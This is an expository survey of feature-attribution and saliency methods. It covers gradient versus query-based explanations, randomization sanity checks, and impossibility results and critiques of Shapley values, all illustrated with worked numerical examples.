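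All eight methods in the table satisfy implementation invariance, so their scores depend only on f. For a smooth function, someone with black-box access can estimate the gradient by raising one feature slightly, querying the model again and dividing the change in output by the change in the feature. White-box access therefore saves these methods queries but gives them no extra information about f. Implementation invariance is also a limitation, because none of the eight could help a user find out whether a developer built A or B.

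Using gradients saves little time for a model with two features. In the example above, C-LIME needs about three times as many noisy copies as SmoothGrad to reach the same accuracy, but each gradient takes a few times as long as a query.

The difference in computation between query-based and gradient-based methods becomes very large for a model with thousands of features. A linear fit with d slopes and an intercept needs at least d + 1 queries, so a 100 × 100 greyscale image needs 10,001, while one backward pass returns all 10,000 slopes. Agarwal and colleagues calculate how many noisy copies of the input are enough to guarantee a given accuracy. With everything else fixed, the number grows in proportion to ln d for SmoothGrad and d ln d for C-LIME. These are worst-case guarantees, and the paper's experiments needed far fewer copies. Sundararajan and colleagues make a similar comparison for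 Shapley values. On a 100 × 100 image, following a single order of adding the pixels takes 10,000 queries, whereas Integrated Gradients needs a few hundred gradient computations at most.

LIME scores patches of an image instead of pixels to reduce computation. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) show in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that when LIME uses many altered copies of the image, its score for a patch is close to the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores inside that patch. A user who can only query the network can therefore get a coarser version of much the same map. However, the number of copies needed can be large. *GLIME* reports two LIME runs on the same image that each used 16,384 copies, and the similarity between their results was still below 0.4, where 1 means identical.

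Full access would remove that noise, but the scores would still be the coefficients of a linear summary.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

At (2, 3), C-LIME and SmoothGrad both approximate x₁x₂ by

g = 6 + 3(x₁ − 2) + 2(x₂ − 3)

The function g is very accurate nearby. At (2.1, 3.1) it gives 6.5, and the true value is 6.51. It is less accurate farther away. At (4, 6) it gives 18, and the true value is 24.

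Han and colleagues call the general result a no-free-lunch theorem. For any explanation g*, there is a neighbourhood of the input being explained where the error of g* is at least d(f, G), the smallest worst-case error that any function in G can achieve over all inputs.

To prove this, we take the new neighbourhood to be the straight line from x₀ to the input where g* has its largest error. The largest error on this line is then the worst-case error of g* over all inputs. This can't be smaller than d(f, G), which is the smallest worst-case error that any function in G can achieve.

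We can work out this limit for x₁x₂ when x₁ ranges from 0 to 4 and x₂ from 0 to 6. The function g is off by 6 at each of the four corners, and no linear function can do better. For any linear function, the values at (4, 6) and (0, 0) add up to the same total as the values at (4, 0) and (0, 6), but for x₁x₂ the totals are 24 and 0. The errors at the four corners must make up that difference of 24, so at least one of them must be 6 or more. The limit is the same whether someone knows the formula for f exactly or can only query it.

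The theorem is weaker evidence against per-feature scores than it might appear. It holds for any set of simple functions, so it applies to small decision trees too. It also doesn't show how far away the bad inputs are, and the model may never receive them. For a nonlinear f, the theorem rules out a single linear summary that is accurate everywhere. It rules nothing out if f is linear, because d(f, G) is then zero. A reader of the scores (3, 2) needs to know the range over which they hold, and the scores don't include it.

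Han and colleagues also tested how the choice of neighbourhood affects comparisons between methods. They ranked the features by each method's scores, changed the lowest-ranked ones and measured how far the prediction moved, which should be only a little if the ranking is good. When they set features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. SmoothGrad beat LIME in the noise test because the test used SmoothGrad's own neighbourhood, so that result alone does not show that gradients are better than queries.

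### Methods the result doesn't cover

The framework's version of LIME differs slightly from the one people run. Han and colleagues require f and g to take the same kind of input, and note that the original algorithm breaks this rule when it represents a continuous input with ones and zeros. The original also has a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. *GLIME* finds that this penalty can dominate the fit when most altered copies have tiny weights, which makes the scores too small.

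For tables of numbers, LIME sorts each feature into bins by default, but C-LIME does not. This difference affects the explanation of even a linear model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME without the bins recovers the model's weights given enough samples, unlike the on-and-off version that Han and colleagues analyse.

Researchers also disagree about whether SHAP belongs in the family. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) treats LIME and gradient methods as local linear models but leaves out Shapley-based methods because it is unclear what region their scores describe. Han and colleagues can include Kernel SHAP because they allow a neighbourhood to consist of copies of the input with features set to zero, even if those copies are far from the original.

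Several well-known saliency methods fall outside the framework. DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation fail implementation invariance, so their scores can't approximate f. Han and colleagues exclude Guided Backpropagation partly because its output hardly depends on the model. For the same reason, they exclude Grad-CAM, which weights each channel of an internal layer's activations by its average gradient and shows the result as a heat map.

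*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) presents a different framework that does include DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM. Deng and colleagues split a network's output into effects of single features and joint effects of several features, and show that fourteen methods differ in how they divide these effects among the features. In their example, a network recognizes a study room by computing 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each object counts as 1 if present. With all three objects present, the output is 5. The Shapley value gives the book 3⅔, its own 3 plus a third of the joint effect, while Occlusion gives it the full 5. Deng and colleagues judge one version of DeepLIFT faithful by their principles for dividing effects, even though DeepLIFT fails implementation invariance.

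DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM use more of the network than its input gradient, so queries alone can't generally reproduce their scores. The equivalence between queries and gradients therefore doesn't show whether using the network's internals makes these methods better or worse.

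## Saliency maps that barely change when the network is randomized

If limited access is the problem, methods that use more of the network than its input gradient, such as Guided Backpropagation, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, should have an advantage over LIME. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a map depends on what the network has learned by replacing the learned weights with random numbers and computing the map again.

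One of their examples is an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones. They trained a network on the task and made a Guided Backpropagation map for the X-ray. Then they replaced all the network's weights with random values, erasing what it had learned, and made a second map. The two maps were "virtually indistinguishable".

### The two tests

The randomization test has two versions. In the cascading version, the experimenter starts with the output layer and randomizes one more layer at each step until reaching the input, comparing each new map with the original. In the layer-by-layer version, the experimenter randomizes a single layer and keeps the others intact to see which layers the map depends on.

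In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of these labels right. A network can only do this by memorizing the images, and its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map is the same for both networks, it can't be explaining how the images relate to their labels.

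For photographs, Adebayo and colleagues mainly used Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet images, and randomized it in 17 steps. They also used a small convolutional network and a simple fully connected one, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The random-label test used only these small networks.

They measured the similarity between two maps in four ways:

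- Spearman rank correlation compares the order of the pixels when sorted by score. It is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated orders.
- The same correlation on absolute values ignores whether a pixel raised or lowered the output.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of matching patches.
- A comparison of histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) checks whether edges in the two maps run in the same directions.

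To calibrate the four similarity measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs against pure noise. The average similarity was within 0.002 of zero on all four.

### Which maps changed

The plain gradient passed both tests, and Adebayo and colleagues also count Grad-CAM as passing. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. Neither map changed, no matter how many layers of weights the experimenters randomized. The Guided Backpropagation map changed somewhat in the random-label test, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a reader could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

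The result for Grad-CAM depends on the measure. Its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed about as high as it did for the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, so two of them may have similar structures even when they highlight different places.

Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were given random weights, and three of the four measures stayed high. But the rank correlation that took signs into account fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so whether a given pixel counted for or against the class had become random.

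This happens because both methods multiply a gradient by the input, or by its difference from the baseline. Suppose four pixels have values (0, 0, 1, 1) and the baseline is black, with all values zero. If the trained network's average gradient is (2, −1, 3, −2), the scores are (0, 0, 3, −2). If a random network's average gradient is (−1, 4, −2, 3), the scores are (0, 0, −2, 3). The signs are reversed, but a heat map of absolute values shows two dark pixels and two bright ones in both cases. A black pixel scores zero with any network, so the digit stands out from its background even if the network can't recognize digits.

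Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect by leaving out the multiplication. On an Inception network with random weights, this cut the SSIM of Integrated Gradients almost in half. They also tested BERT, a language model, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, so they added up the scores in each list to get one score per word. A sentence has no outline that could survive in the scores, and after randomization the typical similarity to the original scores was close to zero with or without the multiplication.

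In a 2018 note replying to the original finding, Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, showed that the method passes the cascading test if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. That is a good defence of the scores, but it doesn't help someone who looks at a heat map of absolute values.

### How a backward rule loses the output layer

Several methods besides Guided Backpropagation fail the randomization test. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) tested a group of methods that send a relevance score back through the network by special rules instead of using the gradient. They used 200 images and three networks: VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which both classify photographs, and a small six-layer network. Most of the methods failed, including Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop and the common versions of LRP, but DeepLIFT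 passed.

Sixt and colleagues also found the problem without randomizing the network. They used one version of LRP to explain the same photograph for two classes, "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel". The two maps were almost identical, so they can't explain why the network scores one class higher than the other.

This version of LRP uses a rule that passes back only positive relevance. Suppose unit j in one layer has relevance Rⱼ. The rule divides it among the units in the layer below according to how much each of them helped to activate j:

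Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ (wᵢⱼhᵢ)⁺ / Σₖ (wₖⱼhₖ)⁺ ] × Rⱼ

Here hᵢ is the activation of unit i in the lower layer, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. Each step down the network therefore multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries, whose columns each add up to 1.

Suppose every layer has two units, and the matrix at each step has the rows (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.7). The first unit passes 80% of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 20% to the second. The second unit passes 30% to the first unit below and 70% to the second. To explain "cat", we start with relevance (1, 0) at the output, and to explain "dog", we start with (0, 1).

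| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.45, 0.55) |
| 3 | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.525, 0.475) |
| 5 | (0.613, 0.388) | (0.581, 0.419) |
| 10 | (0.600, 0.400) | (0.599, 0.401) |

The gap between the two explanations halves at every layer. After five layers they are nearly the same, and both are approaching (0.6, 0.4), which depends only on the matrix, not on the class we wanted to explain.

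The product of the matrices is approaching rank one, so its columns all point in nearly the same direction. Multiplying it by any starting scores gives nearly the same pattern, only brighter or dimmer, and software usually removes that difference by rescaling the heat map before showing it. Randomizing the output layer changes the starting scores, but this barely affects the heat map.

In a real network, each layer has a different matrix. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices still approaches rank one if the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. This happens because multiplying by a non-negative matrix mixes its columns in non-negative proportions. The result always lies between those columns, so the range of possible directions shrinks with each layer.

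The theorem describes an infinite sequence of matrices, but VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights, so Sixt and colleagues measured how fast the range shrinks. In a simulation with non-negative random matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16, all the columns of the product pointed in the same direction, to within rounding error, after seven multiplications. They also put two unrelated sets of random relevance scores into the upper layers of trained networks and compared the scores that reached the bottom. For nearly all the methods that failed, the cosine similarity was at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction.

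Convolutional layers slow this down, because their filters mix information only between neighbouring parts of the image. The upper layers can still make one region of the map brighter than another, even if they can't change the details within it. Sixt and colleagues saw this in a version of LRP that uses a gradient-like rule in the last few layers, which other researchers had proposed as an improvement. Its maps for VGG-16 changed after randomization, but mostly in the brightness of whole regions. The new rule didn't solve the problem on ResNet-50.

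### Why the gradient and DeepLIFT escape

The gradient is also a product of one matrix per layer, but these matrices contain negative numbers, so their product doesn't necessarily push every vector toward the same direction. For example, a matrix with the rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) rotates its input by about 37 degrees. After five such layers, "cat" has become (−0.997, −0.076) and "dog" has become (0.076, −0.997). They remain at right angles after any number of these layers.

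Having some negative numbers doesn't always prevent convergence. Sixt and colleagues tested versions of LRP that subtract a share of negative relevance, and the most commonly used one still converged. A version with a much larger negative share converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisy.

DeepLIFT keeps separate totals for positive and negative contributions, measured against a reference input. At each layer, each total feeds into the other, because a negative weight turns a decrease in one unit into an increase in the next. Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing to check that it was what kept DeepLIFT from failing. Each total was then computed through its own chain of matrices. Multiplying two matrices without positive entries gives one without negative entries, so both chains approached rank one, and the altered DeepLIFT failed like the other methods.

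DeepLIFT still fails implementation invariance, meaning that its attributions can differ between two networks that always give the same output. This is almost the opposite of the problem with LRP's positive-only rule, which ignores differences between networks that affect the output.

### Why Guided Backpropagation fails

Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back. This step isn't a multiplication by a fixed matrix, so the rank-one theorem doesn't apply. Sixt and colleagues instead cite a 2018 analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that the method tends to reconstruct the input image.

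A network with one hidden layer shows how this can happen. Suppose

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x)

where wⱼ holds the weights from the pixels to hidden unit j, and vⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output. The gradient is the sum of vⱼwⱼ over the active units. If we replace the output weights vⱼ with random numbers, about half of them are negative. Much of the sum cancels out, and what is left is noise that differs with every random draw.

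Guided Backpropagation drops the units whose output weight vⱼ is negative, so all the remaining multipliers are positive. With many hidden units, the sum is then close to a constant times the sum of the wⱼ over all the active units, and it hardly depends on the individual output weights. Randomizing the wⱼ doesn't fully remove the pattern either. A unit is active only if wⱼ · x is positive, so its weights resemble the image to some degree, and adding up many such sets of weights gives something like the image itself.

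Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the code Adebayo and colleagues used had kept the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM exactly the same even when the layers near the input were random. The original report of no change at all was therefore too strong. But in the corrected experiments, the Guided Backpropagation maps still did not depend on the last layer, which combines what the network has detected into a score for each class.

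### Whether the result depends on the pictures

On an MNIST image, a good map for a trained network should highlight the digit. But a random network also responds mainly to the digit, because the image contains nothing else. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the similarity between two maps in such a case may be due to the task rather than the method. ImageNet photographs have a weaker version of the same problem, since most show one object near the centre.

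Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which trained and random networks should have different maps. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. In another, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some of the digits and trained one network to identify the digit and a second to identify the added shape. Both networks were 99% accurate. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and neither map looked like that of a random network.

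They also placed pairs of small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object that belonged to a particular group of five classes. The trained network was about 77% accurate. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both pictures for a random network.

These results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model, but they don't show that it responds to every part of the model. Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with fully random ones, so the differences could have come from the lower layers, which can learn to respond to an espresso and not to a baboon. Sixt and colleagues had found that the method ignores the last layers, and that finding still stands. They had also blamed pictures of single objects, but for hiding this fault. If a photograph contains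 only a cat, nobody notices that the map for "dog" would have been the same.

Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that the test may be too weak to be useful. If both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation pass on well-chosen tasks, the test gives no reason to prefer either. They suggest comparing methods on the task a user cares about, with artificial images whose correct map is known.

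### Noise and layers that stay the same

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that methods that do badly on the randomization test can do well on a different test. They took the regions of a photograph that a method scored highest, replaced them with blurred copies, and measured how far the network's confidence fell. It fell further for regions chosen by Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP than for those chosen by the gradient, Gradient × Input or Integrated Gradients. Most of the team had helped to invent LRP, so they had a stake in the result, but they tested three networks and averaged the results across 1,000 photographs.

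The two results are compatible. If a photograph shows one object, a method can find the important regions by highlighting that object, even if its output doesn't depend on the class it is supposed to explain. Binder and colleagues also concede that blurring produces somewhat implausible images.

Their main complaint about the randomization test is that it rewards noise. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

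where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in matching patches of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, a covariance of 0.9 gives a value of 0.90, while a covariance of zero gives 0.005. Low similarity counts as success, so a method that drew new random scores for every network would do almost perfectly. The gradients of deep networks look rather like noise, which may explain part of their good results.

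Passing the test is therefore no evidence that an explanation is right. For example, a method that computed the gradient and then reversed the ranking of the pixels would pass whenever the gradient did. Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map shouldn't change completely while the lower layers are intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no higher layer can either, so a correct map scores the lake zero both before and after the upper layers are randomized. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and both feed into a unit with random weights. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that the weak group's will exceed it at most about 3% of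 the time.

Some networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input directly to its output. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of ResNet-34, which has such connections, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. Because the network's behaviour stayed much the same, a faithful map should change little too.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, and Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check. But their arguments don't account for the failure of LRP's positive-only rule. Its maps for the cat and the dog came from a single trained network, so structure left over in a randomized network can't explain why they matched. The two classes share the lower layers, so their maps should be somewhat similar, but not nearly identical. Binder and colleagues used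 a mixture of LRP rules in their own demonstration, most of which favour positive contributions without discarding negative ones.

### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix these problems in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Two of the four had worked on the paper by Binder and colleagues. One of their fixes reduces noise by averaging the maps for 50 slightly altered copies of the image before making any comparison. It also randomizes the network from the input upwards, so that intact lower layers can't preserve the old pattern.

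The averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad look worse, as the noise argument predicts, and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation. But the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for only a small part of the original result.

Their other repair doesn't compare maps directly. It measures how complex the scores are, using the entropy of their histogram, and calculates

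(entropy after full randomization − entropy before) / entropy before

A positive value counts as a good result, because Hedström and colleagues expect a random network to produce a less orderly explanation. None of ten methods was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset. However, this measure can miss real changes. If a map's high scores moved from the dog to the sky but the overall mix of scores stayed the same, its entropy wouldn't change and the method would score zero.

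Researchers still use the original test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, applies it to the last three layers of VGG-16 as a "complementary diagnostic tool" and cites the objections of Binder and colleagues.

### What happens to LIME and SHAP

LIME and Kernel SHAP compute their scores from the model's outputs, so their scores depend on the last layer, unlike those of Guided Backpropagation. If randomizing a layer changes the outputs they query, the scores will change too, unless the changes cancel in the fit, as they do when the same constant is added to every output. If randomization doesn't change those outputs, the scores should stay the same, because the model still behaves the same way on those inputs.

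*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports the test for both methods on 565 ImageNet photographs. After VGG-16 and a vision transformer were fully randomized, the absolute scores had a low rank correlation with the original ones, but the HOG similarity was still about 0.86. The software computes the image patches from the photograph, not the network, so the patch borders appeared in every map. On ResNet-50, the randomized network's output no longer depended on the patches, and the maps were blank.

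The choice of measure matters for other query-based methods too. RISE hides random parts of an image, queries the model each time, and gives a pixel a high score if the output tends to be high when that pixel is visible. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of explanations for medical images, RISE maps before and after randomization had a cosine similarity close to 1, but the ranking of the patches changed. Cosine similarity can be high just because all the scores are positive and similar in size. For example, (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, although they rank the two patches in opposite orders. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested a different query-based method on a single pair of images, a bee and a fly, and found rank correlations of 0.3 or less for the first three layers.

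The failures of Guided Backpropagation and LRP are evidence against the idea that full access to a network corrects the errors of methods that only query it. The two algorithms had access to every weight, but their rules discarded information that LIME gets from the network's outputs. The plain gradient has the same access and does respond to the last layer, so the failures came from defects in these particular algorithms, not from their access.

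The per-feature format didn't cause it either, since the gradient, LIME and Guided Backpropagation all give one score per feature. For Integrated Gradients, the cause was partly how people display the scores, because randomization scrambled their signs and a heat map of absolute values hid the change.

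## Exact feature scores that still mislead

A user can discard Guided Backpropagation as a badly designed algorithm, and can reduce the sampling noise in Kernel SHAP by running more queries. Neither remedy helps if scores still mislead when they are computed exactly from a model whose formula is known.

### Two opposite functions with the same score

Suppose a model has one feature, x, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. The model could be the straight line f(x) = x, or it could rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8 and then fall with slope −1, reaching 1 at x = 1.

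| | Straight function | Bent function |
|---|---|---|
| Output at 0 (the baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| Output at 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Output at 1 (the input) | 1 | 1 |
| Output at 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| SHAP and Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at the input | 1 | −1 |

Both methods satisfy completeness, so with one feature the score must equal f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both functions. For the bent function, Integrated Gradients gets this 1 by summing a rise of 1.2 and a fall of 0.2 between 0 and 1.

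Someone who wants a higher output should raise x if the model is straight and lower it a little if the model is bent, but knowing that the score is 1 doesn't help them choose.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues (preprint 2022, published 2024) prove that the same thing can happen at any input if the class of possible models is flexible enough.

In the thought experiment, a user must choose between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the input, such as "the output rises as this feature increases" and "the output falls as this feature increases". The user knows the model only through the scores and chooses by applying a rule to them. The rule can be as complicated as the user likes, and it can also use the input, the baseline and a coin toss.

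Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the lowest probability of a right answer over all the models whose output rises, and sensitivity is the lowest probability over all the models whose output falls. A coin toss gets 0.5 on both. Always answering "falls" gets 0 and 1. Any rule that ignores the scores gets two numbers that add up to 1. The theorem is that if the scores come from a complete and linear method, then for every possible rule

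specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so the user has no guarantee of doing better than someone who never looked at the scores.

A method is linear, in the sense used here, if, for any model that is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, it gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP, but say it would need a different proof.

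The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. This is nearly always true, since a single row of training data there is enough. It further assumes that the model class includes functions that behave in the specified way inside the neighbourhood and continue in straight segments outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions, but linear models can't, and a linear model's scores do show how its output will change.

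To see how the proof works, suppose we want a model that equals x between 0.9 and 1.1 but gets a score of −5. We set its output to 6 at x = 0, lower it in a straight line to 0.9 at x = 0.9, and make it equal x from there. Its score is 1 − 6 = −5, although its output rises with x near the input. By changing the output at x = 0, we can combine any score with any behaviour near the input.

For any two behaviours the user wants to tell apart, there are two models that behave in those ways and have identical scores. Any rule based on the scores must therefore treat the two models alike. If it answers "falls" with probability p, it is right about one model with probability p and about the other with probability 1 − p, and these add up to 1. For a model with many features, we build one such function per feature and add them, and by linearity each feature keeps its score.

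The scores mislead because each one measures how far its feature has moved the output from the baseline, while the user wanted to know how the output would change next. Omitted interactions aren't the cause, since the features in these models don't interact.

### From the worst case to typical models

Specificity and sensitivity are both worst-case measures, so one difficult pair of models is enough to make them low. A rule could score poorly on them and still be right about most of the networks that people train.

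Knowing something about the model can help too. Suppose a lender builds a model whose output can move in only one direction as income rises, which excludes the bent function. If an applicant's income is above the baseline and has a positive score, a higher income can't lower the output, though it might leave it unchanged. But limiting how steep the model can be isn't enough. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their theorem still holds with such a limit.

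Bilodeau and colleagues also consider functions of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They prove that, for suitable baselines, the score and the slope have opposite signs for more than a quarter of these functions. For example, x² − x has slope 1 at x = 1. If the baseline is 0.9 half the time and −0.9 the other half, the average baseline output is 0.81. The output at 1 is 0, so the score is −0.81 even though the output is rising. With this baseline and n = 2, the signs differ for about 31% of the functions.

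This result is a problem only for people who look only at the sign of the score. For the baseline above and n = 2, the score is 0.19a − 1. Anyone who knew that the model belonged to this family could work out a from the score and so know the whole function.

### Tests on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested networks trained on eight real datasets. Five were tables, covering the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in *E. coli* and the age of abalone (a shellfish). The other three were the image collections MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Test accuracy on the seven classification tasks ranged from 80% to 100%. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test cases per network.

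They found the right answers by querying the networks. For each feature they tested, they made 20 copies of the input in which only that feature changed, by up to 10% of its range in either direction. The outputs answered two questions:

- Is the average output higher when the feature goes up than when it goes down?
- Does the output vary more than it does in 80% of a comparison sample of 100 other cases?

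They then tried to answer both questions from the scores alone. For the question about direction, they checked whether the score was above a threshold. For the question about variation, they checked whether its absolute value was above a threshold. They repeated this with 40 thresholds and plotted how often each one gave true and false positives.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets, but all five methods were close to guessing on the images. Changes of 1% to 50% of a feature's range gave similar results. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for a local slope to be a good guide.

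The question about direction puts SHAP at an unnecessary disadvantage. For f(x) = 3x at the input −1, with a baseline of 0, the SHAP score is −3, so a test based on high scores would wrongly indicate that raising x lowers the output. Dividing the score by the input's difference from the baseline, −1, would give the correct slope of 3, but the experiment didn't include this step. Because Bilodeau and colleagues had rescaled the tables so that every feature averaged zero, the mistake could affect any input below the average.

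It may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zero than with each feature's minimum value. No input is below the minimum, so that baseline gives the scores the right signs for a linear model. Even with that baseline, though, the results were often close to guessing, so wrong signs can't be the whole problem. Other researchers had also read scores without dividing them by anything, as in the experiment, so the test measures a mistake that people make.

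Some of the scores in the experiments were approximate. Kernel SHAP used 100 background samples and 500 subsets of features on the tabular data, and on the images the software hid blocks of pixels instead of single pixels. The gradients were exact and did no better on the images, so approximation is unlikely to be the main cause there. Still, the theorem is stronger evidence that exact scores can mislead than the experiments are.

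### The top score for an irrelevant feature

The theorem assumes continuous features. For binary features, *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a counterexample, a decision tree with four features. We can think of the tree as an alarm with a mute switch and three sensors. The alarm sounds (output 1) only if the switch is off and exactly one sensor is on.

They explain the case (0, 0, 0, 0), in which the switch is off, no sensor is on and the alarm is silent. Their baseline is all 16 combinations of the features, weighted equally. The alarm sounds in three of them, so the average output is 3/16. The exact Shapley values are 0.172 for the mute switch and −0.120 for each sensor.

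The mute switch has the largest absolute score, but it isn't why the alarm is silent. No sensor is on, so muting the alarm would make no difference.

The calculation covers every combination, so sampling didn't cause this. Correlated features didn't cause it either, because the four features are independent in this baseline and the marginal and conditional versions of SHAP therefore agree.

Marques-Silva and Huang use a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features S is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the others take:

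for every input z, if zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(z) = f(x)

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we remove any feature from it. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. For the silent alarm, the only abductive explanation consists of the three sensors. If all three stay off, the alarm stays silent whatever the switch's setting, but if we leave any sensor free, the alarm might sound. The sensors are therefore relevant and the mute switch is irrelevant.

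Marques-Silva and Huang also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features at every possible input, about 1.05 million cases. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one for at least one input, but this happened in no more than about 10% of the individual cases. An irrelevant feature had the largest score, as the mute switch did, in 1.9% of the functions and 0.16% of the cases. These percentages don't show how often the problem occurs in practice, because most of the functions are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones that nobody would train a model to compute. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of features above two or three, but doesn't show how common they are.

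### Disputes about relevance

Marques-Silva and Huang argue that neither a positive nor a negative sign is right for the mute switch, because it plays no part in keeping the prediction or in changing it. They are answering the objection that the signs already explain the result. The switch has a positive score, meaning that it pushes towards an alarm, while the sensors have negative ones, so on this view someone who asks why the alarm is silent could ignore the switch. In about 12% of the functions, they also found irrelevant features that had the same sign as a relevant feature and a larger score.

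A better reply is that the Shapley value is a correct answer to a different question. Learning that the mute switch is off doubles the average output, from 3/16 to 3/8, because the alarm can't sound when it is muted. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) accept that one could describe their results as a mismatch between two notions of importance, which might not be a problem in itself. They argue that relevance is the better notion because of its link to adversarial examples, meaning altered inputs that change the prediction. They prove that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the prediction. We can make the silent alarm sound by turning on one sensor, without changing the mute switch.

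Huang and Marques-Silva's first paper on the subject, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), makes a stronger case for their definition with a model that copies x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, because x₁ selects x₂. The value of x₃ makes no difference unless x₁ changes, and changing x₁ alone is enough to change the output. Even so, the exact Shapley value of x₃ is 0.125.

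But Marques-Silva and Huang's description of irrelevant features as "absolutely unimportant" is too strong for the mute switch, which would decide whether anyone heard the alarm if a sensor came on later. Relevance also depends on every conceivable input, including impossible ones. A feature counts as relevant even if it can change the prediction only for a 19-year-old with thirty years of repayment history. And the definition doesn't distinguish a feature that matters in one strange case from one that matters in thousands.

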